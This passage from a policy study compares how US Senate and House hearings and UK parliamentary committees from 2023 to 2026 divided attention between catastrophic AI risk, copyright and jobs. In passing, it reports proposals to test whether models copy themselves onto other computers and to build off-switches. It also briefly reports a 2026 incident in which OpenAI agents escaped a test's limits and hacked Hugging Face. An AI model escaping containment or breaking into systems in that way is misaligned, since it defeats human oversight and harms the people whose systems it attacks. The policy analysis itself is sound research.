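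A senator who was worried about jobs changed the subject to employment, and Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, went along with it, predicting that the jobs of the future would be better. Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of AI companies, then remarked that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not said what was. Altman said only after this that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world", and he did not explain how. No union or rights holder had any part in this exchange.

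John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, raised the risk of catastrophe more directly. He asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use the technology to kill everyone, and to name two or three rules they would adopt. Altman proposed an agency to license models above a certain capability, tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model copying itself onto other computers, and independent audits. Marcus wanted a safety review before any system reached 100 million people, an agency that could recall products, and more money for safety research. Montgomery preferred to regulate particular uses of AI.

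Several senators liked the idea of an agency or a licence for AI, though most were worried about dangers other than catastrophe. Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power plants, which need a licence, but he had begun by talking about a child driven to suicide by bullying through an app. Peter Welch wanted an agency to deal with privacy, bias, intellectual property and disinformation. Many others referred to Congress's failure to regulate social media. Senators who hardly mentioned catastrophe therefore supported a central demand of the frontier-risk agenda, which suggests that other worries about AI can help that agenda.

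Creative work came up often. Marsha Blackburn, who represents Tennessee and its music industry, had asked ChatGPT for a song in the style of the country singer Garth Brooks. She wanted Altman to promise that OpenAI would not train on songwriters' and artists' work without their consent. Altman agreed that creators should have control and share in the benefits, but he did not make that promise. Amy Klobuchar asked about payment for local newspapers, and Mazie Hirono described an AI-made song that imitated the band BTS. Hirono then moved on to licensing for AI and agreed that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, could cause major harms.

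Near the end, Hawley listed AI's potential harms as lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of people's behaviour and opinions, and damage to elections. His list included neither catastrophe nor copyright. Marcus said "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk". Altman thought it was right to spend most of the time on current risks, but asked senators to discuss more capable systems too. The law firm Akin Gump's *Congressional AI Hearing Summaries* (2023), written the same day, listed the committee's main concerns as intellectual property, disinformation, privacy, and economic and job security.

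### The July hearing

Ten weeks later, the same subcommittee spent much of its time on catastrophic harm. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (2024), Blumenthal opened by talking about machines out of control, engineered viruses and "potentially even human extinction". He later imagined an AI system that could decide by itself to contaminate Washington's water supply. He still called job losses one of the worst nightmares, but now mentioned them alongside extinction.

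The choice of witnesses probably explains much of the change. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks. He wanted new models to pass safety tests, some run by government experts, before release. Bengio wanted licences for developers and research into defences against AI that had escaped human control. He estimated that good regulation could make such an escape about a hundred times less likely. Russell proposed requiring an off-switch that worked whenever a system copied itself or broke into other computers, and taking dangerous systems off the market. The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, which Bengio and Russell both signed, had also appeared between the two hearings.

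The senators took up many of these ideas. Blumenthal asked about "safety brakes", qualifications for testers, and a duty to report serious incidents, which all three witnesses supported. Hawley asked each witness what Congress should do first.

The discussion still included creators and workers. Blackburn complained that voice cloning and imitation were depriving musicians of their living. Russell called this a very important issue but said he was no expert on copyright, and recommended a law professor for a future hearing. When Klobuchar asked about a federal right over one's name, image and voice, Bengio said he would go further and punish the counterfeiting of people at least as severely as the counterfeiting of money. He also told Hawley that society needed ways to share money with people who lose out, such as artists, because it is often impossible to trace an AI system's output to particular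 training data.

Bengio, from the frontier-risk side, was supporting performers, and he gave up very little by doing so. None of the three witnesses had come to ask for a likeness law, and they all used their opening statements to discuss other subjects. But the exchange shows that a scientist worried about losing control of AI readily backed a performers' demand.

Hawley was more concerned with labour. He cited a newspaper report that workers in Kenya had earned between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour for screening violent and sexual material for ChatGPT, and asked why American workers should not have well-paid jobs in the industry. He said his priorities for legislation were workers, children, consumers and national security. Frontier-risk advocates could appeal to the last of these, as Amodei did when he presented biological attacks as a threat to national security.

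Accounts of the Senate Judiciary hearing of July 25, 2023 emphasised different subjects. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) praised the "substantive discussion of existential risks". *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, expressed surprise at how much of the hearing concerned the subject. Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) highlighted the power of large technology companies, supply chains and jobs sent abroad. Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders About Principles for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* started with election security. Researchers who relied on the senators' press releases would therefore underestimate how much of the hearing was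 about catastrophic risks.

Thirteen senators attended the May hearing and five attended the one in July. The difference may partly reflect Altman's fame and the novelty of the first hearing, and Blumenthal said that many members were still flying back to Washington on the afternoon of the second. Still, the July hearing on frontier risk reached fewer new senators than the general hearing in May, where everyone could raise a favourite issue.

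### A different room for copyright

The Judiciary Committee already had a subcommittee on intellectual property, which covered copyright. Its chair, Chris Coons, a Democrat who also sat on Blumenthal's subcommittee, told Altman in May that it would hold hearings on patents and copyright in June and July. Axios' *First look* (2023) presented the June hearing as a follow-up to Altman's appearance. The witnesses at that hearing came from Google, the drug company Novartis, two universities and a think tank, and discussed patents, innovation and competition.

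The July hearing was the important one for the creative sector. Senator Chris Coons' *Senator Coons chairs second Judiciary IP Subcommittee hearing on artificial intelligence* (2023) lists the hearing's three questions: how AI companies use protected works for training, whether this infringes copyright, and whether anyone should be able to own copyright in what AI produces. *The Senate Held a Hearing About AI and Intellectual Property* reports that the five witnesses included Jeffrey Harleston, general counsel of Universal Music Group. Karla Ortiz, one of the three artists suing Stability AI, testified alongside an executive from that company.

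The copyright hearing on 12 July did not prevent the hearing on frontier risk 13 days later. Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023) counts the 25 July hearing as the Senate Judiciary Committee's fifth on AI that year. Blumenthal chaired two of the five, Coons chaired two, and a human rights subcommittee held the other. The committee could therefore add hearings on copyright without taking dates away from Blumenthal. This fits the theory that separate venues increase a legislature's capacity.

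The House of Representatives had a similar arrangement. Its intellectual property subcommittee held its first AI hearing on 17 May, the day after Altman testified, as CQ Congressional Transcripts' *House Judiciary Subcommittee on Courts, Intellectual Property and the Internet Holds Hearing* (2023) records. The subcommittee must have planned the hearing before Altman testified, so his testimony can't have prompted it. ChatGPT's release probably increased interest in both agendas. The subcommittee held the third hearing in the series in 2024, on protection for inventions and creative works made with AI's help.

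However, committees with separate calendars still share the same senators. On the morning of Altman's testimony, the Senate's Homeland Security Committee was also holding a hearing on AI in government, and Alex Padilla had to go back and forth between the two. Two Senate subcommittees held AI hearings on 12 September, according to Miller (2023) in *Transcript*. A second hearing can therefore reduce attention to the first even if both go ahead, because members miss testimony and their staff have less time to prepare. Attendance lists and speaking time would help to measure this crowding out.

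Blackburn and Klobuchar also raised creators' complaints at Blumenthal's hearings, so the division of subjects was not complete. But these complaints took up little of the July hearing, and Blackburn noted that the committee had already explored fair use. Blumenthal may have been freer to concentrate on frontier risk because senators had another place to discuss copyright.

### Nine forums, a roadmap and a House report

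On 13 September 2023 the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened the first of nine AI Insight Forums, organised with Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. More than 150 outside experts took part over three months. Unlike hearings, the forums were closed to the press, so there are no transcripts showing which warnings senators took up.

The first forum was a general discussion, and more than 60 senators came. The guests included Altman, Elon Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Microsoft, but also the leaders of the AFL-CIO, the Motion Picture Association and the Writers Guild of America West. The established coalitions therefore had seats from the beginning. The other eight forums covered:

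- innovation
- the workforce
- high-impact uses, such as health care and finance
- elections and democracy
- privacy and liability
- transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright
- risks, including "doomsday scenarios"
- national security

Bengio and Russell attended the forum on risks, and representatives of record labels, film studios and performers attended the one on copyright. Schumer had planned forums on both subjects, so the two groups did not have to compete for one.

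In May 2024 the four senators published a roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, with a section for each of the eight subjects. On creative work, they suggested that committees consider a law on likeness and voice, consider whether developers should disclose their training data, and review the Copyright Office's reports. On frontier risk, they wanted committees to work out when a model should need testing before release, and to assess how likely artificial general intelligence was and how dangerous it might be. On labour, they supported training and wanted developers and employers to consult workers and unions.

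The senators mostly asked committees to "consider" or "explore" these things, and proposed no bills for them. They were much more definite about money, backing at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and development. Economic competition, already prominent in the federal documents that Schiff studied, seems to have been a stronger rival to each agenda here than the other agenda was.

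The House's bipartisan task force, led by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu, published a report of about 250 pages with 89 recommendations in December 2024. The report had a chapter on intellectual property and another on education and work. It had none on catastrophic risk, although related points appeared under national security and in the discussion of openly released models.

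| Subject | Insight Forums (2023) | Senate roadmap (May 2024) | House task force report (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | One forum, shared with transparency | One section, shared with transparency | One chapter |
| Work | One forum | One section | One chapter, shared with education |
| Catastrophic risk | One forum on risks, and part of national security | One section on risks, and part of national security | No chapter |

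The House report is better evidence for crowding out than anything in the Senate's 2023 hearings, but it is still weak. Lieu had signed the statement on extinction, so the task force's leaders knew about the issue. They also preferred to regulate AI sector by sector and in small steps. Copyright fits easily into that approach because it already has its own laws, office and committees, while a danger that the most capable models could pose in any sector is harder to fit in. The report could therefore have lacked a chapter on frontier risk even if no musician had complained to Congress. The number of chapters wasn't fixed either, so the one on intellectual property need not have replaced another.

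The Republicans took control of the Senate in 2025, and Hawley became chair of a subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism. He held a hearing in July on AI companies' use of pirated books and other protected works, and another in September on chatbots that had harmed children. In June, a House committee on competition with China had heard from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and some of its members had asked about loss of control. Some of the attention to catastrophe in Congress had thus moved to a committee concerned with national security, so looking only at Hawley's hearings would exaggerate how far creators and children had displaced it.

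### What a larger count would need

A few hearings can show how a conversation changed direction, but not how often this happens. *CoCoHD* (Hiray, Liu and colleagues, 2024) could be a starting point for measuring that. The dataset covers 32,697 congressional hearings from 86 committees between January 1997 and January 2024, with transcripts for all but 262. Its records include titles, dates, members and witnesses.

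Testing for crowding out would require several additions to the dataset. It ends before the last two "Oversight of AI" hearings, the Senate roadmap and the change of Senate majority. It may also lack many hearings from 2023, because official transcripts can take months or years to appear. The government did not print the transcripts of Blumenthal's first two hearings until 2024. Hiray and colleagues also found no House Energy and Commerce Committee transcripts for 2021 and 2022, which would provide a baseline from before ChatGPT.

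Researchers would also have to identify more of the subcommittees, since the dataset names them for 17,507 hearings, a little over half. Without those names, it would list Coons's copyright hearing and Blumenthal's frontier-risk hearing under the same committee, and researchers could not compare subcommittees.

Hearing titles reveal little about content. "Principles for Regulation", for example, could describe almost any of these hearings. To study attitudes to fossil fuels, Hiray and colleagues used keywords to narrow more than two million sentences to about 160,000. They labelled 1,000 by hand and trained language models to classify the rest. Researchers could do the same for catastrophic harm, creative work and jobs, preferably with two people labelling each sentence in the sample and separate counts for witnesses and members.

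Anyone labelling the hearings by topic would have to label whole exchanges as well as single sentences. Blumenthal, for example, read Altman a sentence about the end of humanity, but the answers he got were about employment.

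## British committee reports and debates

A British select committee usually ends an inquiry with an agreed report, whereas an American committee can hold a hearing without ever agreeing on what it learned. The British reports have numbered paragraphs and footnotes to the evidence, so readers can count how much space each subject got and check whose evidence the members relied on.

### Two Commons reports in August 2023

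Two House of Commons committees reported on AI within two days of each other at the end of August 2023. The science committee's interim report on AI governance listed twelve challenges, starting with bias and privacy, with copyright eighth, employment tenth and existential risk last. The challenges were not necessarily in order of importance. Listing them also required few trade-offs, since the committee could add existential risk without removing copyright.

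The culture committee's report on AI and creative technology dealt mainly with creators' rights. The committee wanted ministers to abandon a planned copyright exception for text and data mining and to win back the creative industries' trust. It left catastrophic harm to other committees. The two committees had different members and staff, so neither report is likely to have taken much time from the other. The US Senate divided the subjects in a similar way that summer.

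The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee finished its inquiry in May 2024. Its *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* endorsed the government's policy of leaving AI to each sector's existing regulators. That policy, like the US House task force's sector-by-sector approach, suited copyright better than frontier risk.

### The Lords report of February 2024

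The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) is the best British document for comparing the two agendas because it covers copyright, jobs and catastrophic risk together. The committee heard 41 witnesses and read more than 900 pages of written evidence.

The executive summary sounds like a victory for creators over the frontier-risk agenda. The peers wrote that the government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". They called wider concerns about existential risk "exaggerated", and said that ministers could not "sit on their hands" over copyright while the courts spent a decade deciding. But a count of the report's paragraphs gives a different impression:

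| Subject | Numbered paragraphs (of 259) | Conclusions and recommendations (of 61) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic and existential risk, uncontrolled spread of models, and mandatory safety tests | 37 | 9 |
| Copyright | 32 | 8 |
| Jobs | About 5 | 2 |

The peers gave catastrophic harm slightly more space than copyright, and far more than jobs. They also wanted the government to do more on safety, with mandatory tests for "high-risk high-impact" models and powers to suspend a model's release or withdraw it afterwards. They thought it naive to rely on voluntary promises, because the recent turmoil at OpenAI had shown that a company's leaders could change suddenly, and because Britain had no testing agreements with Chinese developers.

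The report separates catastrophic from existential risk. The peers took the first term from the government's National Risk Register, which defines a catastrophe as more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in economic damage. They judged a catastrophe unlikely within three years but possible, and were troubled that the government's chief scientific adviser could not name any agreed warning signs. They wanted the AI Safety Institute to publish warning signs as an immediate priority.

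They were much less worried about existential risk, which they thought almost certain not to materialise within three years and highly unlikely to within ten. Their witnesses were more divided. Phil Blunsom of the AI company Cohere saw no strong existential risk from language models. Stuart Russell, who had testified to the US Senate that July, said that current systems lacked abilities such as long-term planning, but he could not rule out researchers adding them within 20 years.

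The peers found no plausible evidence of imminent mass unemployment and recommended retraining for workers who lose out. The witness list does not include the TUC, and the unions it does include, such as the National Union of Journalists, represent writers and other creators. Workers outside the creative industries had as little representation in this inquiry as at Blumenthal's hearings.

### Who wanted to rebalance?

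The peers based much of their case on a timeline. In April 2023 the government promised £100 million for a taskforce to develop British AI and encourage people to use it. In September ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute, with about £400 million to spend by the end of the decade. Between July and September the government also disbanded two advisory groups with broader remits. The minister responsible, Viscount Camrose, said it had done so to become more agile.

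The peers cited no witnesses from record labels, publishers or performers' groups in support of their call to rebalance. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist, complained that the government had gone into "the tunnel of safety and security risks" and was neglecting skills, industry's adoption of AI and help for disrupted sectors. The Open Data Institute, a non-profit, thought that big technology companies had largely shaped the Bletchley summit's narrow agenda. Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai argued that people learn the skills needed for AI safety by working on commercial models. The Royal Academy of Engineering warned that a country without an AI industry would lose influence over international standards. This part of the report cites the National Union of Journalists only as a critic of the government's 2023 white paper.

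The peers' desire for commercial and academic success explains their call to rebalance much better than creators' complaints do. They explicitly asked for more support for "commercial opportunities and academic excellence". They also wanted faster action on present harms, including fraud, disinformation and child abuse images, but most of their evidence on those harms came from security specialists and public bodies.

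The peers' use of Russell's evidence is doubtful. They cited him when they questioned the government's growing focus on making "AI systems safe" instead of encouraging responsible innovation. In the same part of his evidence, which the report quotes at greater length elsewhere, Russell argued that developers should design safe systems from the start because adding safeguards afterwards does not work. His argument is for more ambitious safety work and gives little support to a shift towards commercial opportunity.

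The claim that existential risk was a distraction also came from outside the creative sector. The peers attributed it to Arnav Joshi, a lawyer at Clifford Chance, and to Andreessen Horowitz, an American venture capital firm that invests in AI. The company Kairoi said these fears also distracted people from AI's opportunities. Critics of the industry were the best-known users of the distraction argument in 2023, but by the time of this report an investor with an interest in lighter regulation was using it too.

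The chief scientific adviser said that the government's work remained balanced even if its public language had shifted. The peers listed some projects that supported this view, including a £400,000 competition on fairness in AI. But that sum is a thousandth of the AI Safety Institute's long-term budget, so they had reason to be sceptical. Camrose conceded that the government's tone had alternated between stressing innovation and risk, and hoped to give them equal emphasis in future.

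The peers came closest to showing that one issue had crowded out another when they criticised the government's support for regulators. In March 2023 ministers had promised central teams to coordinate regulators' work on AI. Eight months later, regulators who gave evidence did not seem to know what had happened to the teams. The department said the teams had 23 staff. The peers blamed "prioritisation choices" for the slow progress. If they were right, ordinary AI regulation may have lost out to frontier risk, but the peers did not show that officials had moved from one to the other.

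### How rights holders won a chapter

Creative-sector evidence mattered much more in the chapter on copyright. The peers' original call for evidence had no question on copyright, only a sentence noting that rights over training data were uncertain. Many rights holders replied anyway, and one footnote cites 17 of their organisations and companies, including the Society of Authors, PRS for Music and Getty Images.

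Several recommendations closely follow what these witnesses asked for. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, said publishers hesitated to block some companies' web crawlers because the same crawlers might also help readers find their articles through a search engine. The peers then recommended that developers disclose whether their crawlers collect data for AI training. The information company RELX wanted developers to keep records that rights holders could inspect. Google DeepMind said this would be technically challenging, but PRS for Music replied that developers should have designed their products to allow it. The peers sided with PRS and asked for a way to check training data.

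Dan Conway, head of the Publishers Association, wanted a "legislative handbrake" in case the government's talks with rights holders and developers failed. The peers set a deadline of spring 2024, after which ministers should prepare to settle the dispute, by legislation if necessary. They did not give rights holders everything they wanted, because they left open whether creators should have to opt in or opt out.

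The committee was already sympathetic to rights holders. Its remit includes the creative industries, and in an earlier report its members had criticised plans for a wider copyright exception. Lord Hall chaired the City of Birmingham Symphony Orchestra, and Baroness Fraser was on the board of Creative Scotland, which funds the arts. Lord Kamall had an interest on the other side, as an adviser to the Startup Coalition, which lobbies for new technology companies. Rights holders probably owed their chapter both to good evidence and to a committee that already knew their case, advantages that established coalitions often have.

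Frontier-risk campaigners were much less visible. Neither the Future of Life Institute nor the Center for AI Safety is on the witness list. The peers relied instead on Russell, on officials such as the taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, and on government papers published for the Bletchley summit. Frontier risk still received about as much space as copyright, so how much the peers wrote on a subject did not depend on the number of submissions.

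The British Copyright Council is among the sources cited for "widespread concern" that dangerous or defective models could spread beyond anyone's control. A rights holders' body thus contributed to the case for frontier safeguards, though a single footnote is only a small sign of support between the two groups.

### What peers meant by danger

The Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024, after a change of government. The House of Lords' *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) opens with speeches in which peers described very different things as dangers.

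Baroness Stowell, the Conservative who chaired the committee, said the greatest danger was failing to seize AI's opportunities. She still wanted better warning of biological attacks and other catastrophes, and safety tests for the largest and riskiest models, but devoted most of her speech to competition, proportionate regulation and copyright.

Lord Knight, a Labour peer who had joined the committee after it finished the report, said that AI could pose "an extinction risk to humanity" and compared the safeguards it needed with those in medicine and defence. He also called for regulation to protect Britain's cultural industries, and recommended that ministers look at an Australian proposal for a 15 per cent levy on online advertising to help pay for journalism.

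The Liberal Democrat Baroness Featherstone, who had once worked in the creative industries, opened by warning that "creatives and their living are in great danger". She cited a briefing from UK Music, the British music industry's umbrella body, against new exceptions for text and data mining. This is a rare case in which an argument in a debate can be traced to a lobby group. Stowell, too, asked the government not to propose an opt-out without transparency requirements and a means of enforcement. Ministers in effect answered 26 days later by opening a consultation in which an opt-out was their preferred choice. They had also promised a bill on the most powerful models, but had yet to publish one.

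Creators' groups have borrowed the vocabulary of frontier risk more directly. Musicians' organisations have called generative AI an "existential threat" to their industry, much as SAG-AFTRA had used the word about its members' livelihoods. Keyword counts are therefore unreliable, because a search for "existential" would find both these warnings about the loss of a profession and safety researchers' warnings about human extinction.

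Borrowing the word "existential" does not necessarily change what legislators mean by it. The Lords committee defined existential risk as a global threat to human life and kept copyright out of its chapter on risk. It could have argued for including copyright there. By its figures, the creative industries were worth £108 billion, so losing a tenth of that would have passed the economic threshold for a catastrophe. Neither the committee nor the rights holders it quoted made that argument.

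The word "responsible" may have changed in meaning more than "existential" or "safety". In 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee asked ministers to protect copyright in the name of "responsible innovation". By 2026 it was calling for "responsible, licensing-based AI development", according to *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* by SCL, a British society for technology lawyers. Responsible AI had come to include paying for training data, so a minister could promise it and mean only that training data would be licensed. Other committees still used "safety" in its older sense.

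### Committees change places in 2026

The Lords committee's 2026 report was about copyright alone. The peers found that rights holders could not enforce their rights because developers disclosed so little about their training data, and that performers had no adequate protection against imitations of their voice or persona. They warned the government against weakening copyright for "speculative AI gains", SCL reported. The peers had once covered frontier risk as well, but Commons committees were now taking up that agenda.

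In 2023, the science committee put existential risk at the end of a list of twelve challenges. On 4 September 2026, its chair, Chi Onwurah, wrote to the AI minister about an incident in July in which several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face. In the letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah asked whether the government still thought AI companies' voluntary commitments were enough.

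The Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) ten days later. Its MPs and peers focused on discrimination, privacy and people's right to a remedy, and gave the example of AI systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without good reason. Attention to present harms therefore continued as frontier risk became more prominent.

The business committee took evidence on AI and jobs, then on AI safety. The Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) covers the final panel of its inquiry into AI and the workforce, on 8 July. On 13 October the committee, now called the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee and with a wider remit, began taking evidence on safety. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained that they had left over safety concerns. Representatives of those two companies, Meta and Google DeepMind then responded,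 followed by officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). No union or creators' group was on these panels.

The culture committee's chair, Caroline Dinenage, wrote to the creative industries minister on the same day. In the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she urged ministers not to neglect creators in their plans for AI. The TUC and others had raised a similar worry in 2023, when they complained that the Bletchley summit squeezed out artists and small businesses. Dinenage asked six questions, including when ministers would begin a consultation on digital replicas that they had planned for the summer.

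The business committee agreed its report only four weeks after that first session. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November with the number HC 689, the MPs identified ten gaps in Britain's safeguards:

- no definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds
- no legal power to get access to models
- no independent checks on companies' safety claims
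- weak controls on training, containment and the use of models inside companies
- no requirement for evidence of safety before release
- no compulsory reporting of incidents
- no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment
- weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
- inadequate liability and redress
- too little protection for whistleblowers

None of the gaps concerns copyright, and no chapter or section heading mentions it. It would fit best in the chapter on digital rights, but that chapter is only two pages long, and the summary describes it in general terms as covering protections and remedies. The MPs plan further reports from the same inquiry, so they may return to copyright. A separate inquiry had already examined jobs. The MPs reused some of its evidence, but in the opening chapter they cited it on Britain's chance to export AI testing services, not on AI's effect on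 workers.

Here is how the main reports compare:

| Report | Copyright | Jobs | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science committee, August 2023 | Eighth of 12 challenges | Tenth | Twelfth |
| Culture committee, August 2023 | Central | Mainly creators' livelihoods | Not a main subject |
| Lords committee, February 2024 | One chapter | Part of one chapter | Much of the risk chapter, plus safety tests |
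| Lords committee, 2026 | Central | Mainly creators' livelihoods | Not a main subject |
| Business committee, November 2026 | No heading | Separate inquiry | Central |

The change between 2024 and 2026 was partly one of emphasis. The Lords committee had already asked for compulsory tests, the sharing of results with the government and a power to stop a release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made similar demands in much more detail and added others, such as protection for whistleblowers. The Lords committee had therefore helped prepare the case for frontier regulation, even though it thought ministers talked too much about high-stakes safety.

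On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that humans had to remain in control of AI. The transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes four principles: control at every level, transparency about risks and incidents, independent verification, and the use of AI for good. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, said that they echoed many of those in HC 689. Burnham credited the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), other world leaders and conversations with AI companies. The institute had just warned him that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. Given that warning, the Lords committee's hope in 2024 that concern about existential risk would decline looks premature.

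The dates only weakly support the idea, which Dinenage's letter might suggest, that frontier risk was now crowding out copyright. The consultation on digital replicas was already late when the business committee began its safety inquiry, although the Hugging Face incident in July could have taken up ministers' time. Copyright had also become less urgent in March, when the government stopped preferring an opt-out. Dinenage noted that many in the creative industries were relieved.

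Dinenage's own explanation was that the government had been reorganised. In 2024 Camrose was minister for both AI and intellectual property, so the same person answered the Lords committee's questions on catastrophe and on copyright. By autumn 2026 the AI minister worked in the Cabinet Office and the business department, the creative industries minister worked in the culture department, and Dinenage could not tell which of them was responsible for AI and copyright. Splitting the responsibilities between departments may reduce competition for a minister's time, but it also makes it easier for an issue to have nobody in charge of it.

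## The British copyright exception that was withdrawn twice

Between 2022 and 2026, a Conservative government and then a Labour one proposed to let AI developers copy protected works without asking the owners, and both backed down. These were the creative sector's clearest victories in British AI policy. They are good evidence of how an established coalition wins, but weaker evidence on whether copyright campaigns draw legislative attention away from frontier risk, because the first dispute ended before most legislators had heard of it.

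### The 2022 proposal

Since 2014, British law had allowed text and data mining without the copyright owner's permission, but only for non-commercial research. On 28 June 2022 the UK government announced that it would extend this exception to any purpose. Anyone with lawful access to a work, such as a subscriber, could have mined it. Owners could still have charged for access, but not extra for mining, and unlike owners in the EU, they could not have opted out. A publisher with a paid database might have raised its subscription price, but a photographer whose pictures were free to view online would have had no access fee to raise.

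Ministers presented the plan as a benefit of leaving the EU and hoped it would attract AI companies to Britain. Research libraries welcomed it, as did Wendy Hall, then acting chair of the government's AI Council. The science minister, George Freeman, said it would bring the law up to date.

The government had not worked out what the exception would cost. When the Conservative MP John Whittingdale asked about this in July, Jane Hunt, a business minister, said that the consultation had produced "very limited quantitative evidence" and that an impact assessment would come with the legislation (UK Parliament, *Arts*, 2022). Rights holders soon supplied their own figure.

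### Seven months of opposition

On 11 October Dan Conway of the Publishers Association and Paul Fleming of the performers' union Equity gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry *A creative future* (2022). Conway estimated, without explaining the calculation, that mining licences were worth £335 million a year to publishers, about 5 per cent of the industry's £6.7 billion. He also objected that a huge American company would get the same free access as a small start-up in the north of England.

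Conway saw little sign of AI replacing people in consumer publishing, while Fleming said that synthetic voices had already taken over much of the work on radio jingles. Fleming also wanted new rights for performers, which Conway did not ask for. But both opposed the exception, and Conway said that campaigning as "the creative industries" let sectors like his "club together and carry some real heft".

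Ministers soon began to give way. On 14 November Freeman promised talks with the affected sectors, according to UK Parliament's *Copyright* (2022). Eight days later Julia Lopez, a minister in the culture department, told the Lords committee that her department was "not convinced of the value of this piece of work" and that she was "fairly confident" it would not proceed, according to the UK Parliament transcript. The Intellectual Property Office (IPO) belonged to the business department, so Lopez was publicly doubting another department's policy.

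Lord Foster, the Liberal Democrat whose question had prompted that answer, then pressed for a firm guarantee in the Lords on 8 December, as recorded in UK Parliament's *Arts and Creative Industries Strategy* (2022). The committee's report, published on 17 January 2023, called the plan "misguided" and wanted ministers to pause it immediately, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and the creative industries*. The IPO had still not dropped the plan, and Pinsent Masons' *UK text and data mining copyright exception proposals* quotes a spokesperson saying officials were still discussing how to implement it.

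The plan ended on 1 February, when the Liberal Democrat MP Sarah Olney opened a Commons debate on AI and creative workers' rights. She had surveyed more than 200 creative workers, and quoted UK Music, Equity and two other industry bodies. The four backbenchers who spoke came from four different parties, and all criticised the plan. One of them, the Conservative Damian Collins, who had briefly been minister for the digital economy, said the IPO had recommended the most extreme option it had considered.

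Freeman replied that the government would not proceed. When pressed on whether this was official policy, he admitted the cabinet committees had not yet cleared it, but said both responsible ministers agreed. He also said that the government had published the proposals after he left office, during a period of political turmoil. That cannot be right, since the June announcement quotes him, as science minister, supporting them.

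### Why the campaign worked

The culture department was probably the coalition's greatest advantage. A British government needs agreement among its ministers before it legislates, so rights holders could stop the exception without winning a vote in Parliament. They needed the culture department to object and the department proposing the exception to decide it was not worth defending. Advocates of the frontier-risk agenda had no comparable department before the government set up its AI taskforce in 2023.

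Economic figures also helped the opponents, although they were weaker evidence than they seemed. Lopez told the Lords committee that the creative industries contributed £116 billion to the economy, and Labour's Chi Onwurah used a figure of £115 billion in the February debate. Both figures cover the whole sector, but the exception would have put only a small part of it at risk, at least at first. Conway's £335 million was closer to the sum at stake, but it came from an interested party. The government had no figures to offer in response, and Freeman later said that one of the lessons was to collect better data.

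The message was also simple, and almost everyone in the sector repeated it. Unions and employers who bargain against each other over pay could agree that nobody should take their work for free. UK Music's chief executive said in *Cross-party MPs support against copyright exception leads to key ministerial announcement* (2023) that the whole music industry had united against "music laundering", a phrase Olney had used in the debate. Magazine publishers worked through two wider bodies, the Alliance for IP and the British Copyright Council, according to PPA's *Text and Data Mining copyright exceptions unlikely to go ahead, says Minister*.

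Allies in Parliament used this agreement to question ministers repeatedly in public. Foster got Lopez to state a view, the Lords committee produced a report that MPs could cite, and Freeman had to answer on the record in Olney's debate. A backbench motion had also called on the government to scrap the exception, citing the Lords committee in support.

Political turmoil alone does not explain why ministers dropped this policy. Britain had three prime ministers in 2022, and dropping an inherited policy is less embarrassing than dropping one's own, but new ministers keep most of the policies they inherit. Freeman blamed the "huge response", which he thought officials should have anticipated.

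Frontier risk played almost no part in this episode. The closest anyone came to raising it in the February 2023 debate was Onwurah's remark that opaque AI systems might "diverge from our intended objectives". The debate took place seven weeks before the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, and Parliament had paid so little attention to catastrophic harm that creators could hardly have diverted any from it. Their coalition was therefore already strong before the two agendas began to compete, and its later successes can be explained without assuming that it drew attention away from frontier risk.

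### The code that nobody signed

Freeman thought the existing law had problems. Researchers had told him that they often could not find out who owned online material, and he wanted a solution that both sides could accept. In May 2023 he promised that the government would work with AI developers and rights holders on a code of practice by the summer (UK Parliament, *Copyright*, 2023).

No voluntary code appeared over the summer. In February 2024, the government conceded in its reply to the white paper consultation that the group it had brought together could not agree on an effective one.

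Neither side had much reason to compromise. Rights holders believed that the law already required developers to ask permission, so a code that allowed any unlicensed training would have left them worse off. Developers could train models in countries with looser rules, and a strict British code would have cost them money for little in return. Ministers had also not said what they would do if the talks failed. The Lords committee tried to put pressure on both sides that same month by proposing a deadline for legislation, but the talks had already collapsed.

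The code's failure was a setback for rights holders as well as ministers, because the code was the coalition's first chance to get new commitments on licensing and disclosure. Rights holders' ability to refuse a bad deal had protected them in 2022, but developers could also refuse a deal.

### The opt-out and the data bill

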